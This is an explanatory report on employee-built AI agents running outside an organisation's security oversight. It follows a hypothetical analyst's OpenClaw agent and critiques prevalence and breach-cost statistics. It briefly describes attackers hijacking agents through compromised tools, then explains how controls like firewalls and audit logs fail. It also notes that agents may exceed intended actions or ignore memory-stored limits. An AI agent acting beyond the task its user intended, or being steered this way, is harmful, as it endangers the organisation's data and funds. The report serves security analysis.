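# Risks from AI agents built outside an organisation's security perimeter

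## What are these agents, and how does an employee build one?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other programs, reads the results and continues until it judges the task done. Asked to pay the electricity bill, an agent can search the mailbox for the bill, read the amount, open the payments page and fill in the form, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to pay. Researchers and vendors have not settled on one definition, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the security agencies of five countries, gives a similar description. It describes an agentic system as one that joins a language model to tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning, and that pursues loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention.

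Many organisations openly buy or build AI agents. An unapproved agent, also known in the industry as a "shadow agent", is one that accesses an organisation's systems or data without review by the people responsible for security. Its builder may mean no harm. An employee who wants to automate a tedious task needs only a free evening and a credit card to build one.

### The security perimeter

The security perimeter is the boundary within which an organisation can see, permit and stop activity. It used to be easy to draw, because a company had an office network with a firewall between it and the internet. Only machines inside the firewall were trusted.

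That picture had stopped matching most companies well before anyone built agents. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote that a typical enterprise no longer has a "single, easily identified perimeter". Staff work from home, use their own devices and keep company data in cloud services outside the company network. The old design also let an attacker who got past the edge move freely inside. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, had already publicised the idea of "de-perimeterization" in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust" for the approach that grew out of it. Under zero trust, a request gains no trust from where it originates. The organisation checks the account and the device before it opens a session,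 and grants only the access that the account needs. NIST's later practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, assumes that staff and partners use resources on company premises and in several clouds from any place and any device.

The perimeter now consists of accounts, devices and permissions. A clerk at her kitchen table is inside it if she signs in to her work account on a company laptop, while a visitor in the lobby is outside it even with the office wifi password. Agents can get inside it too, because people can let a program use their accounts. Rose and colleagues already counted applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" that may ask for access, so the theory could cover agents from the start, but an organisation can only assign permissions to subjects it knows about.

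### An accounts analyst builds an agent

Suppose an accounts analyst at a company of a few hundred people spends much of her week on supplier invoices, which arrive by mail. She compares each one with the purchase order on the shared drive, looks up the supplier in the finance system and drafts a payment for her manager to release. She decides to hand this work to OpenClaw, a free, open-source program, and installs it on her company laptop.

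OpenClaw is an agent framework, a code library or ready-made program that supplies an agent's loop, memory and connections to tools. Once an employee starts it on her laptop, the running program is the agent runtime, which executes the actions the model chooses. Many people use the same framework, but her runtime is separate from theirs and holds her own keys.

OpenClaw installs with one command, and a first conversation takes about five minutes to reach, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*. The laptop needs Node.js, a free program that runs JavaScript. The "Quick start" option searches the computer for existing AI access, such as a login to the coding assistants Claude Code or Codex, tests it with a real request, saves the settings and opens a control page in the browser. The analyst has no such login, so she opens a personal account with a model provider, adds twenty dollars in credit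 and pastes the account's key into the settings. The installer also offers to keep OpenClaw running in the background, and she accepts. On Windows, this creates a scheduled task or, if the machine doesn't allow that, an entry in her personal startup folder.

The key gives the runtime access to a model API. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Through a model API, the runtime sends text to a language model running on the provider's computers and receives text back, and the provider charges her card. ArchWiki, a manual written by users of the Arch Linux operating system, tells newcomers to have a model key, a search-engine key and a messaging app ready before they begin, and warns that the model provider may ask for a deposit.

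Nothing yet connects the agent to the company's services. She adds those one at a time.

She connects her mail first. A sign-in page from the mail service opens in her browser and lists the permissions the program is requesting: to read her mail and to send mail as her. She clicks "Accept". This is an OAuth grant, a user's consent that lets a program act on the user's account within stated permissions, without learning the password. Some companies require an administrator's approval for this, but hers does not. The mail service then issues a token, a string that proves to a service that a program may act for a given account. Like a hotel key card, a token opens only certain doors, and it works for anyone who holds it.

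The agent needs no further permission to use the shared drive. Her laptop already shows the drive as a folder, and a program that runs under her login can open, change or delete whatever she can.

The finance system has a business API, meaning one that gives access to mail, files or records rather than to a model. The analyst creates a token on her own settings page that allows the agent to read records and draft payments. Her manager still has to release each payment. The agent now has permission to use the system but lacks information about how it works. There are two common ways to supply that information. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The other is a skill, an installable package of instructions and code for a particular task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder whose main file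 explains, largely in ordinary language, how to do the task and which tools to call. The OpenClaw project keeps a public directory of skills called ClawHub. The analyst finds a skill for her finance system there, written by someone she has never heard of, and installs it.

She leaves web access on so that the agent can look up suppliers. Last, she connects it to a chat service so that she can reach it from her phone. OpenClaw works with Slack, Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp, Signal and others, but Telegram is the quickest to set up because it needs only a token for a "bot" account. She creates the bot with her personal Telegram account and sends it a greeting.

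The agent can also run commands on her laptop, though she never consciously gave it permission. Under the default for a single trusted user, described in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the program runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval. The developers say they chose this default intentionally for ease of use. They also tell users that the assistant can run arbitrary commands, read and write files and use network services.

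### From a message to a drafted payment

On Friday morning the analyst types "draft payments for this week's invoices" into Telegram. The runtime first assembles a package of text, which OpenClaw's *Agent loop* says includes standing instructions, installed skills and context files. It adds the conversation so far, then sends the package to the model provider in what freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as a standard API call.

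The model replies with either text for the user, which normally ends the turn, or a request for a tool, which is a function that the agent may call, such as "send mail" or "run command". The request is text in a fixed format that names the tool and the values to use, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice" since Monday. The runtime reads the request, performs the search with the mail token, adds the result to the package and sends everything back to the model. The model now has eleven messages and chooses again. It requests the first attachment, then the matching purchase order, the supplier's record, a draft payment and so on, for perhaps forty rounds, until it produces a message for the user instead of another request. Anthropic's guide to its library for building agents, *How the agent loop works*, describes the same cycle that OpenClaw uses.

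Nobody wrote those forty steps down beforehand. If a purchase order is missing from the drive, the model may search old mail for a copy, write to the supplier, or draft the payment anyway. Each is a reasonable reading of a one-line instruction, and the analyst will learn which one it did only if the final message includes it or she checks the record.

The model produces text but does not connect to the finance system itself. The runtime holds the access tokens and makes the requests, which reach the company's services from the analyst's laptop under the analyst's name. Because the model chooses each next step from the text it receives, the runtime also sends invoices, bank details and whatever else the tools return to the model provider, under a contract between that provider and the analyst personally.

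By default, OpenClaw lets a run continue for up to 48 hours on each attempt with a given model. A backup model that takes over gets another 48 hours, and setting the limit to zero removes it. A run can also start without a message from the analyst. OpenClaw's *Docs hubs* lists scheduled jobs, a periodic "heartbeat" and a connection to Gmail's notification service, any of which can start a run. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes this ability to act unprompted as one of the program's distinguishing features, with morning briefings and inbox monitoring as examples. The analyst schedules her invoice run for seven o'clock every morning, so it will run even when she is on holiday, provided the laptop is on.

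### What the agent keeps between runs

The model does not remember the analyst's invoices from one day to the next, so the runtime has to save whatever the agent will need and send it to the model again. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that there is "no hidden state" and that memory consists of plain text files in a folder on the user's machine. One file holds the user's preferences, and another, the long-term file, holds lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of each session. Dated files hold daily notes. A background process, which the developers call "dreaming", moves the useful parts of those notes into the long-term file, leaving out material it has marked as untrusted.

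After a month, the analyst's long-term file might contain the names of the main suppliers, the day her manager approves payments, and a note about a disputed delivery. The runtime also stores its settings and transcripts of past sessions, and has access to her keys. Her laptop therefore holds a second, informal record of the accounts department's business, in a folder that isn't on any company list.

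An agent can break a rule that is saved only in its memory. Suppose the analyst tells the agent never to draft a payment above €5,000 without asking. The runtime saves the instruction, and the model will probably comply when it reads that instruction next week. But OpenClaw's developers warn that memory does not enforce policy. They direct users who need hard limits to approval settings and to sandboxing, which means running the program in an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and accounts it can reach. Unlike the saved instruction, the rule that the analyst's account cannot release payments is enforced by the finance system, so it holds whatever the model does.

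### Degrees of being outside

The analyst could have built the same agent in other places, and the company's position would have been different in each. That position depends mostly on where the agent runs, who pays for the model, and whose identity the agent uses.

| Where the runtime runs | Who typically pays for the model | Whose identity the agent typically uses | What the company can still reach |
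|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptop | The employee, or the company through a subscription it bought for something else | The employee's login and tokens | The device, its network traffic and the accounts |
| Personal device | The employee | The employee's tokens | The accounts only |
| Rented server | The employee | The employee's tokens, copied to a machine that a third company owns | The accounts only |
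| Approved low-code platform | The company | The employee's account, or a connection that several people share | The platform's records and settings, and the accounts |

The analyst's agent belongs in the first row. It runs on a company laptop, on the company network, under her genuine account. The security team could find the scheduled task and delete it in a minute, but nobody knows to look for it. "Outside the perimeter" therefore has to include agents that run inside the network without anyone's oversight.

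In the second and third rows, the agent also runs on a machine the company does not control. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote on the project's blog in January 2026 that the software runs wherever the user chooses, whether on a laptop, a home server or a rented server. Forrester describes enthusiasts who buy a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, just to keep an agent running day and night. If the analyst had done that, her employer would see only the requests that reached its mail and finance services with a valid token. It could still cancel the token, because the accounts belong to the company, but it could not inspect the agent, read its memory or recover the invoices stored there.

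Low-code platforms let people assemble software from menus with little or no programming. The company has approved these platforms, pays for them and can read their records, but it may not have reviewed each agent an employee builds on them, or what that agent is allowed to change.

Who pays for the model determines whose contract covers the data and who can ask the provider for records or close the account. OpenClaw's set-up reuses a login it finds on the machine, so a software engineer whose employer pays for Claude Code could end up running an agent that the employer pays for but hasn't approved. OpenClaw also lets the user connect a model that runs on the computer itself, in which case there is no bill to notice and no outside provider involved.

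Giving the agent its own account would be better than letting it use the analyst's. Auth0, which sells identity software and so has an interest in the matter, advises anyone who wants an agent in a shared workspace to run a separate "work bot" with limited powers and its own credentials. The records would then show which actions were the agent's. Because the analyst's agent appears in them as the analyst, a colleague who reads the finance system's log in March can't easily tell which payments she drafted herself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem with approved agents. When an intruder acts through an agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the intrusion is discovered late.

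In OpenClaw, everyone who can send messages to an agent shares its authority to use tools. If the analyst adds two teammates to the Telegram chat and lets the agent answer them, they can draft payments through her token, even if their own accounts don't allow it. The developers consider this acceptable among people who already trust one another, and tell other users to run separate installations. In May 2026 the OpenClaw security guidance was still written for a personal assistant with a single user. The current version also covers "a mutually trusting team", which is how most office departments see themselves.

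### How an agent differs from shadow IT and unapproved chatbots

Employees have long brought their own tools to work. In *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, Ward (2026) defines shadow IT as the unauthorised, unregulated and untracked introduction of software and services into an organisation, and treats unapproved chatbots as the first wave of its successor, "shadow AI". Do unapproved agents differ from these earlier tools?

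Agents that employees build without approval are partly a form of shadow IT. The classic case of shadow IT is a private file-sharing account used for work, which stores company data where the company cannot protect it. An unapproved chatbot discloses data to an outside provider. When an analyst pastes an invoice into a browser tab, its contents go to a company her employer has no contract with. An agent does both, since it stores company data in its memory folder and sends data to the model provider. The concerns about file sharing and chatbots therefore apply to agents too.

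An agent also takes actions. When a chatbot misreads an amount, the analyst still has to type that amount into the finance system, and she may notice the error. Her agent puts the misread amount into a draft payment itself, and no one sees it until the manager looks at the draft. Ward lists calling APIs, querying databases and modifying production records (the live records that a business runs on) among the things agents can do without human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) similarly contrasts a chatbot that runs in a browser tab and only answers questions with a program that executes tasks.

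Some shadow IT has been changing records for decades. Accounts departments are full of spreadsheet macros and small scripts that do this, often written by someone who left years ago, and they have caused trouble of their own. But a macro performs the steps its author wrote, in order, so a reviewer who finds it can read what it will do. The analyst's agent is harder to predict because its instructions are only a few sentences long, and a reviewer could read them all without learning what it will do about a missing purchase order.

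### How little skill it now takes

An accounts analyst could not have done this in early 2023. The best-known framework at that time was LangChain, a code library released in late 2022, which required programming. The builder wrote each tool as a function, worded the instructions so that the model would answer in a predictable format, wrote code to extract the tool request from the answer, and found somewhere to run the finished program. In 2023 OpenAI reduced this work by adding "function calling" to its model API, which returns tool requests in a structured form. MCP then spared builders from writing a new connector for every service, but someone who could program still had to assemble the agent.

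OpenClaw came with the pieces already assembled. Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay, and has described it as a weekend project that began as a relay for WhatsApp. It went through several names within weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to one of them, Clawd, and the project became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It had 247,000 by 2 March, and Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 372,800 on 19 May. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click, so these figures measure attention and are weak evidence of how many people run the program. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would look after the project.

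In those first months, users still needed some technical skill to run OpenClaw. One of its maintainers warned on the chat service Discord that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who did not understand how to run a command line. But in February the founder of ai.com advertised a version for users "without any technical skills". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware, since visitors could only reserve a user name.

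OpenClaw's own developers then made setup easier in version 2.0, which took them nearly two months and came out on 30 August 2026. They wrote on the OpenClaw blog that installation was the first thing they set out to simplify. A new user now starts with whatever the computer already has, including a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and finishes the configuration by talking to the agent. If the installation fails, a single command runs health checks and offers to pass the findings to a coding agent for repair. Forrester also mentions stories, which it does not vouch for, of agents that write their own skills when a user asks for something they cannot yet do.

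Low-code builders such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio require even less from the user, who picks a trigger and some connections from a menu and describes the task in ordinary sentences. The vendor runs the result on its own servers, so the user doesn't need a command line or a model key and has nothing to install. The user still needs only an account with access to the mail, the files and the finance system, which the analyst's employer gave her on her first day.

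## How many organisations have them, and how good are the figures?

Nobody has published a reliable count of agents like the analyst's. The available figures mostly measure something broader, and headlines often conflate three quantities. The broadest is the use of any unapproved AI tool, such as a personal ChatGPT account. A narrower one is the use of an unapproved agent, which might be a ready-made assistant that the employee only had to switch on. The narrowest is the use of an unapproved agent that an employee built and that can change company records. The analyst counts towards all three, but most people in the broadest group have not built such an agent.

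Unapproved use of AI tools in general is very common. Fortune (2025) reported a study by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Netskope, which sells software that inspects companies' web traffic, found in May 2025 that 60% of the people using AI apps at its customers used personal ones, down 12 percentage points from February. A later Netskope report put the share at 47%, including some people who also used a tool their employer had approved, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. None of these figures separates agents from chatbots.

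### The main estimates for agents

Most of the figures that mention agents come from companies that sell security products. Netskope looked for agents in its customers' traffic. Reco, which sells software for monitoring apps and agents, counted AI tools for its report *The State of Agent Security 2026*. The other three come from surveys of managers: Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, Veeam's *EMEA Organizations Facing a 'Shadow Agent' Crisis*, and a Cloud Security Alliance survey that the security firm Token Security commissioned and The Paypers reported.

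| Source | Figure | Whom and when | Quantity it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | 5.5% of organisations have staff running agents built with a known framework | Some of its customers, February to May 2025 | Self-built agents, approved or not |
| Microsoft | 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work | 1,725 data security leaders in ten countries, July and August 2025 | Unapproved agents |
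| The Paypers | 82% of organisations have agents they did not know about | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Unapproved agents |
| Veeam | 67% of organisations have employees creating AI workflows that IT cannot fully track | 1,000 IT, data and security managers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, April 2026 | Unapproved agents, loosely |
| Reco | 80% of AI tools have no IT oversight | Customer data, August 2026 report | Any unapproved AI tool |

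None of these is an estimate of the narrowest quantity. Netskope's comes closest.

### What the traffic shows

When a program sends a web request, it usually attaches a short label naming itself, called a User-Agent string. Netskope searched its customers' traffic for the labels of popular agent frameworks, such as those beginning with "langchain". It counted an organisation if at least one user there ran such an agent, so 5.5% is a share of organisations and could correspond to a tiny share of employees. LangChain was by far the most common framework, and Pydantic-ai, in third place, appeared in 0.3% of organisations.

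This is better evidence than an opinion, but the method misses a lot. A builder can change the label, and an agent on a home computer may never send anything through Netskope's product. The label also doesn't show whether the agent was approved or what it has permission to do. A LangChain agent might be an official engineering project, and it might only read documents.

The figure is also old. *Shadow AI surge heightens enterprise security risks, study finds* (Watson, 2025) covered the report on 6 August 2025, but the report's data end in May of that year, six months before the first version of OpenClaw appeared. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026), which covers all of 2025, still describes agentic AI as "emerging". OpenClaw requires no programming, so a count of people who wrote their own agents with LangChain is a poor guide to how accounts departments were using agents a year later.

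Netskope's other counts vary widely depending on what it measured. In the same months, 14% of organisations used Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, to develop or run agents, two and a half times the share that ran framework-built agents on their own machines. Programs other than browsers called OpenAI's model API at 66% of organisations. Some of those programs were probably agents, but any purchased product that sends text to OpenAI would look much the same.

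The figure for low-code platforms is higher still. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) bases its headline figure on the company's own records of agents built with Copilot Studio and Agent Builder in November 2025. An agent counts as active if someone has deployed it and it has interacted with a user or run by itself at least once in 28 days. A company therefore counts towards the 80% if it has a single agent that one person tried once. Microsoft acknowledges that IT departments had approved only some of these agents, but doesn't say what share.

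### What managers were in a position to know

The survey figures are much higher than Netskope's 5.5%, but the evidence for them is weaker. The best known is Microsoft's 29%, which a Microsoft press release describes as the share of employees who "report using" unapproved agents. But the survey Microsoft cites was of senior security managers at companies with 500 or more staff, excluding education, government and non-profit organisations. Microsoft hired a research firm, Hypothesis Group, to conduct it. At best, the 29% is those managers' estimate of what other people were doing.

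Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the published account of the survey, doesn't contain that estimate. The only 29% figure in it is the share of managers who named poor integration between security tools as a top problem. Microsoft may have based the estimate on answers it didn't publish, but without the wording of the question, readers can't tell what the managers were estimating. The closest published figure is the 38% of managers who were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight, which doesn't show whether this had happened at their companies.

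Netskope's traffic data make the 29% look high. In May 2025, two months before the survey, an average of 7.6% of people in each organisation used any cloud-based AI app, approved or not. In a quarter of organisations, more than 25.6% did. Fewer people should be using unapproved agents than AI apps in general. The two samples differ, and Netskope cannot see what employees do on their own phones, but a gap this wide suggests that many managers were thinking of chatbots when they answered.

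Veeam's figures depend heavily on wording. The polling company Censuswide surveyed managers at organisations with at least 500 staff in Britain, Germany, France, the Middle East and Africa between 21 and 27 April 2026. Veeam reports that 67% said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT "cannot fully track", and 70% said AI workflows were touching sensitive data "without full oversight". Few managers could honestly claim to track anything fully, so even one at a company with a single approved agent and a patchy log could truthfully agree with both statements. Yet the press release presents the answers as a "shadow agent" crisis. In another release, also based on a Censuswide survey of 1,000 such managers, Veeam reported that 32% had major challenges with shadow IT. That is about half as many, and the difference seems to come from asking a more definite question.

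The Cloud Security Alliance's 82% figure is limited in a different way, because managers can only report previously unknown agents that have since been discovered, or guess that others exist. Reports of discovered agents are useful evidence that agents get past review, but they don't show how many did or how powerful they were.

Every company behind these figures had something to sell. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* ends with a description of Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Veeam (2026) announced its own, Agent Commander, two months before the survey. Reco's summary closes with an invitation to request a demonstration. These commercial interests affect which questions the companies ask and which answers they put in headlines. They don't make the figures false, and companies that sell monitoring software are among the few that can observe agents at work. Some figures may also be too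 low, because managers who lack the means to find agents may underestimate how many there are.

### Counting tools

Reco's four-in-five figure is a share of AI tools, so a browser extension that few people use can count as much as a program the whole office uses. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, reports that the data came from 62 large enterprises in finance, healthcare, retail and telecommunications. IT or security had approved only 20% of their AI tools, against 79% of their third-party applications overall. Because both figures come from the same companies, the gap suggests that their ordinary approval process works and that AI tools are bypassing it. But SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* notes that the category includes browser extensions and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents,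 so the figure covers unapproved AI tools of all kinds.

Reco also gives an average of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms. It is hard to see how Reco could have derived that figure from 62 large enterprises, and its description of its method lists no separate sample of smaller firms.

Reco examined 500 MCP servers from a public registry and found that half could run commands on the host machine and 82% could read or write local files. An employee who installs one of these may well be giving an agent more power than she realises. But Reco chose from published servers, whether or not anyone had installed them at work, so the percentages don't measure how many companies have such an agent.

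### Scanning the internet for OpenClaw

Another way to count is to search the internet for OpenClaw installations. Published counts of exposed installations range from about 42,000 addresses to 135,000 instances. Scanners produce these counts by trying to connect to the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses on the port that OpenClaw's control page normally uses. If something answers, the scanner compares the reply, such as the page title, with what OpenClaw is known to send. A match means that a page that looks like OpenClaw's was reachable from anywhere on the internet at that moment. It does not show which accounts the agent has access to, or whether a stranger could get past the page and take control.

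Counts differ partly because some are of addresses and others are of instances, and one server can run several copies of the program. Rented servers also change addresses, so a count taken over several weeks may include the same installation more than once, which a one-day snapshot would not. A scan for only OpenClaw's current name will miss copies installed under earlier names, while a looser search will pick up decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. The program was also spreading quickly, so two scans a fortnight apart could disagree even if both were right. Reco's report also gives the number 135,000, but for the stars OpenClaw had on GitHub.

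A scan also cannot distinguish a company's machine from a hobbyist's. The public registration of an internet address usually lists an internet provider or a hosting company. A rented server looks the same from outside whether a student uses it to manage his calendar or an employee has copied her work email token onto it. An address registered to an employer is better evidence of business use, though the security team may have set up the machine for testing.

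The scans also miss agents like the analyst's. Her laptop is behind the office firewall and her agent collects its Telegram messages through outgoing connections, so nothing on the laptop responds to a scan. The number of exposed installations could therefore be higher or lower than the number inside companies.

### Gartner's forecast

The largest figure in circulation is a forecast by Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, that an average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. The Fortune 500 employ roughly 30 million people, or about 60,000 each, so the forecast implies around two and a half agents per employee. That is conceivable if every personal assistant and every automated step inside a purchased product counts as an agent, but it would be very surprising if the word meant only programs with their own tokens and the power to change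 records. The forecast covers approved as well as unapproved agents, and the approved ones may turn out to be nearly all of them. It is also not evidence of how many agents any company has today.

### The $670,000 figure

Articles about unapproved AI often put its cost at $670,000 per data breach. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), for which the Ponemon Institute interviewed staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It is the difference between the average breach cost at organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million).

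The same report has two smaller figures that are easily confused with this one. Breaches that involved a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million on average, about $190,000 more than the average for all breaches. When IBM looked at 30 factors one at a time, it associated shadow AI with an extra $200,321. The most widely quoted figure is the largest of the three, and it covers any AI used without the employer's approval or oversight, not agents specifically.

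IBM's summary says shadow AI "added" the $670,000, but the comparison can't show that shadow AI caused the difference. Organisations where staff use a lot of unapproved AI probably differ in other ways that make breaches expensive. They may be larger, hold data in more places, or have overstretched security teams. IBM's other figures suggest that such factors overlap. The same comparison between high and low levels links a complex security system to an extra $740,000, a supply chain breach to $800,000 and a shortage of security skills to $1.57 million. Together with the shadow AI figure, these differences total $3.78 million, most of the $4.44 million cost of an average breach, so they can't all be separate causes whose effects add up.

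IBM acknowledges in its section on method that the sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that the researchers cannot determine how far omitted factors might explain the results. Some of the cost, such as the value of customers who leave, is extrapolated. Because every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, the study cannot show whether unapproved AI makes a breach more likely. IBM (2025) nevertheless told the press that one in five organisations had reported a breach "due to" shadow AI, when the survey question was whether they had experienced a security incident "involving" it.

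The 2026 edition reports higher figures but has the same problems. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and their average cost from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. That is $400,000 above the overall average, roughly double the previous year's gap of $190,000. Comparing the $400,000 with the $670,000 instead would wrongly suggest that the cost of shadow AI had fallen. IBM recruits a different sample each year, so some of the rise may come from who took part. A month after the new edition came out, The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* still quoted the $670,000, next to Reco's new figures.

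Many organisations could also be in the "low or none" group because nobody had looked for shadow AI. In the 2025 report, 37% of organisations had a policy for governing AI, and only 34% of those regularly checked for unapproved AI. This means about one organisation in eight had both a policy and regular checks.

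## Why do existing security controls let them through?

A company that never looks for unapproved AI still has security controls, and the analyst's agent passes through most of them every morning. Suppose one of Friday's eleven messages carries an invoice for €3,180 from a packaging supplier. The agent finds the message, opens the attachment, reads the matching purchase order on the shared drive, looks at the supplier's website, drafts the payment in the finance system and reports to the analyst on Telegram. None of the controls along the way stops the agent, even though they all work as designed.

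### One invoice, seven controls

The office firewall checks each connection against rules about addresses, ports and direction. A typical firewall blocks most connections opened from outside and allows most opened from inside, because staff couldn't browse the web otherwise. The agent opens all its connections from inside. It contacts the model provider, the mail service and Telegram over the same encrypted protocol that a browser uses, and the firewall lets the replies back in, including any instruction the analyst types on her phone at the station. The company could restrict outgoing traffic to approved addresses, but it would have to cover every channel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who finds one channel restricted can use another, and an agent may have access to web browsing, business APIs, chat,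 mail and shell commands.

Login checks apply to the analyst, not to her agent. When she connected her mail, she entered her password and confirmed the sign-in on her phone. This multi-factor authentication is a good defence against stolen passwords, but on Friday the agent uses the token from that sign-in, and no one has to confirm anything. Her finance token works the same way. SecurityWeek, in its account of NIST's zero trust publication, notes that programs may pose a greater threat than people because they usually authenticate with only an API key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that a service that receives such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one.

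The OAuth consent page showed the analyst what the agent could access, but only in general terms. It listed permissions, called scopes, that each name a type of operation. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the permitted recipients or any limit on the content. The analyst expected the agent to send short notes to suppliers about missing purchase orders, but the token she granted lets it email any file it can open to anyone. She also had to agree before the work began, when nobody could know which requests the agent would make.

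Role-based permissions attach rights to a job. In the finance system, an accounts analyst can read supplier records and draft payments, so the system allows the request to draft €3,180. The control does stop the agent from releasing the payment, because the analyst can't release it either. But the role grants the same rights at seven in the morning during her holiday as when she is at her desk. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), traditional role-based control cannot take account of conditions such as the time or the type of device. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance describes it as "answering the wrong question", because agents make decisions with access they already have.

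Data loss prevention software searches outgoing material for content that should stay inside, such as card numbers or documents labelled confidential. The invoice leaves the company in the text that the runtime sends to the model provider. The software can recognise the bank details in it, but whether it does depends on how the company has set it up. A product that inspects mail attachments and browser uploads may never examine an encrypted request from a background program. The company also can't block all bank details, because its accounts staff regularly exchange them with suppliers. A two-line summary of a confidential contract is even harder to detect, because it carries no label and few of the original words. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend tuning data loss prevention to the behaviour of agents, which suggests that they don't expect ordinary settings to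 be enough.

Endpoint protection on the laptop looks for malicious files and suspicious behaviour, such as a program that suddenly encrypts every document. OpenClaw is not malware. The analyst installed it deliberately, and it runs on Node.js, which software developers use every day. It reads her files and contacts web services, as many programs on the laptop do. Attackers already take advantage of the difficulty of spotting harmful activity that looks normal. ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?* says that nearly 80% of the detections in a 2025 report by the security firm CrowdStrike involved no malware. CrowdStrike did detect those cases, so endpoint software can evidently catch more than malicious files, but only if something abnormal happens. Microsoft warned in February 2026 that even an attacker who takes over an agent's credentials often produces activity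 that resembles legitimate automation.

Audit logs record who did what so that someone can check later, but they do not block anything. The finance system's log shows that the analyst drafted a payment of €3,180 at 07:04. The mail service may also record which application used the token, but the file server records only her login, because the agent opened the purchase order as any program on her laptop would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this kind of impersonation from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. If the log shows only the analyst's name, she may later have to answer for the agent's decision.

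All seven controls let the agent through for much the same reason. It makes valid requests with a real employee's authority, over connections opened from inside. The services can check that the account is allowed to draft payments, but not that the analyst wanted this particular payment.

### Authority that stays switched on

The agent uses the analyst's login and tokens, so the company's services treat it as her. Microsoft describes OpenClaw as inheriting the trust, and the risk, of the machine it runs on and the identities it can use. Through this inherited identity, the agent gets permissions that somebody chose for a person. Employers often give staff more access than they need on a given day, partly to avoid constant requests and partly because they trust staff to use it sensibly, but nobody has made that judgement about the agent.

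The agent also has standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. If invoices take the analyst ten hours a week, her finance token is still valid for the other 158. Her password also stays valid, but she has to be there to use it. Surapani and colleagues consider standing privileges a poor match for agents, which cannot determine in advance what a task will require. A builder who wants the agent to work without interruption has an incentive to grant every permission at the start.

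Once granted, an agent's permissions may go unexamined for months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with two invented scenarios. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. In the other, a customer support agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions saved at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time.

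An agent can also become able to do more without anyone releasing new software, as when its owner first lets it read a calendar and later connects mail, files and payments. The analyst's agent gained its access this way in a single evening. She approved each connection separately, and nobody reconsidered the earlier ones when she added the next.

An approval can also remain valid after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's details change or the user withdraws permission. They also warn that an agent may retry an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the finance system saves the €3,180 draft but its confirmation never arrives, the agent might draft the payment again, and the token would be valid both times.

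### The confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts what Hardy called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the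 billing records.

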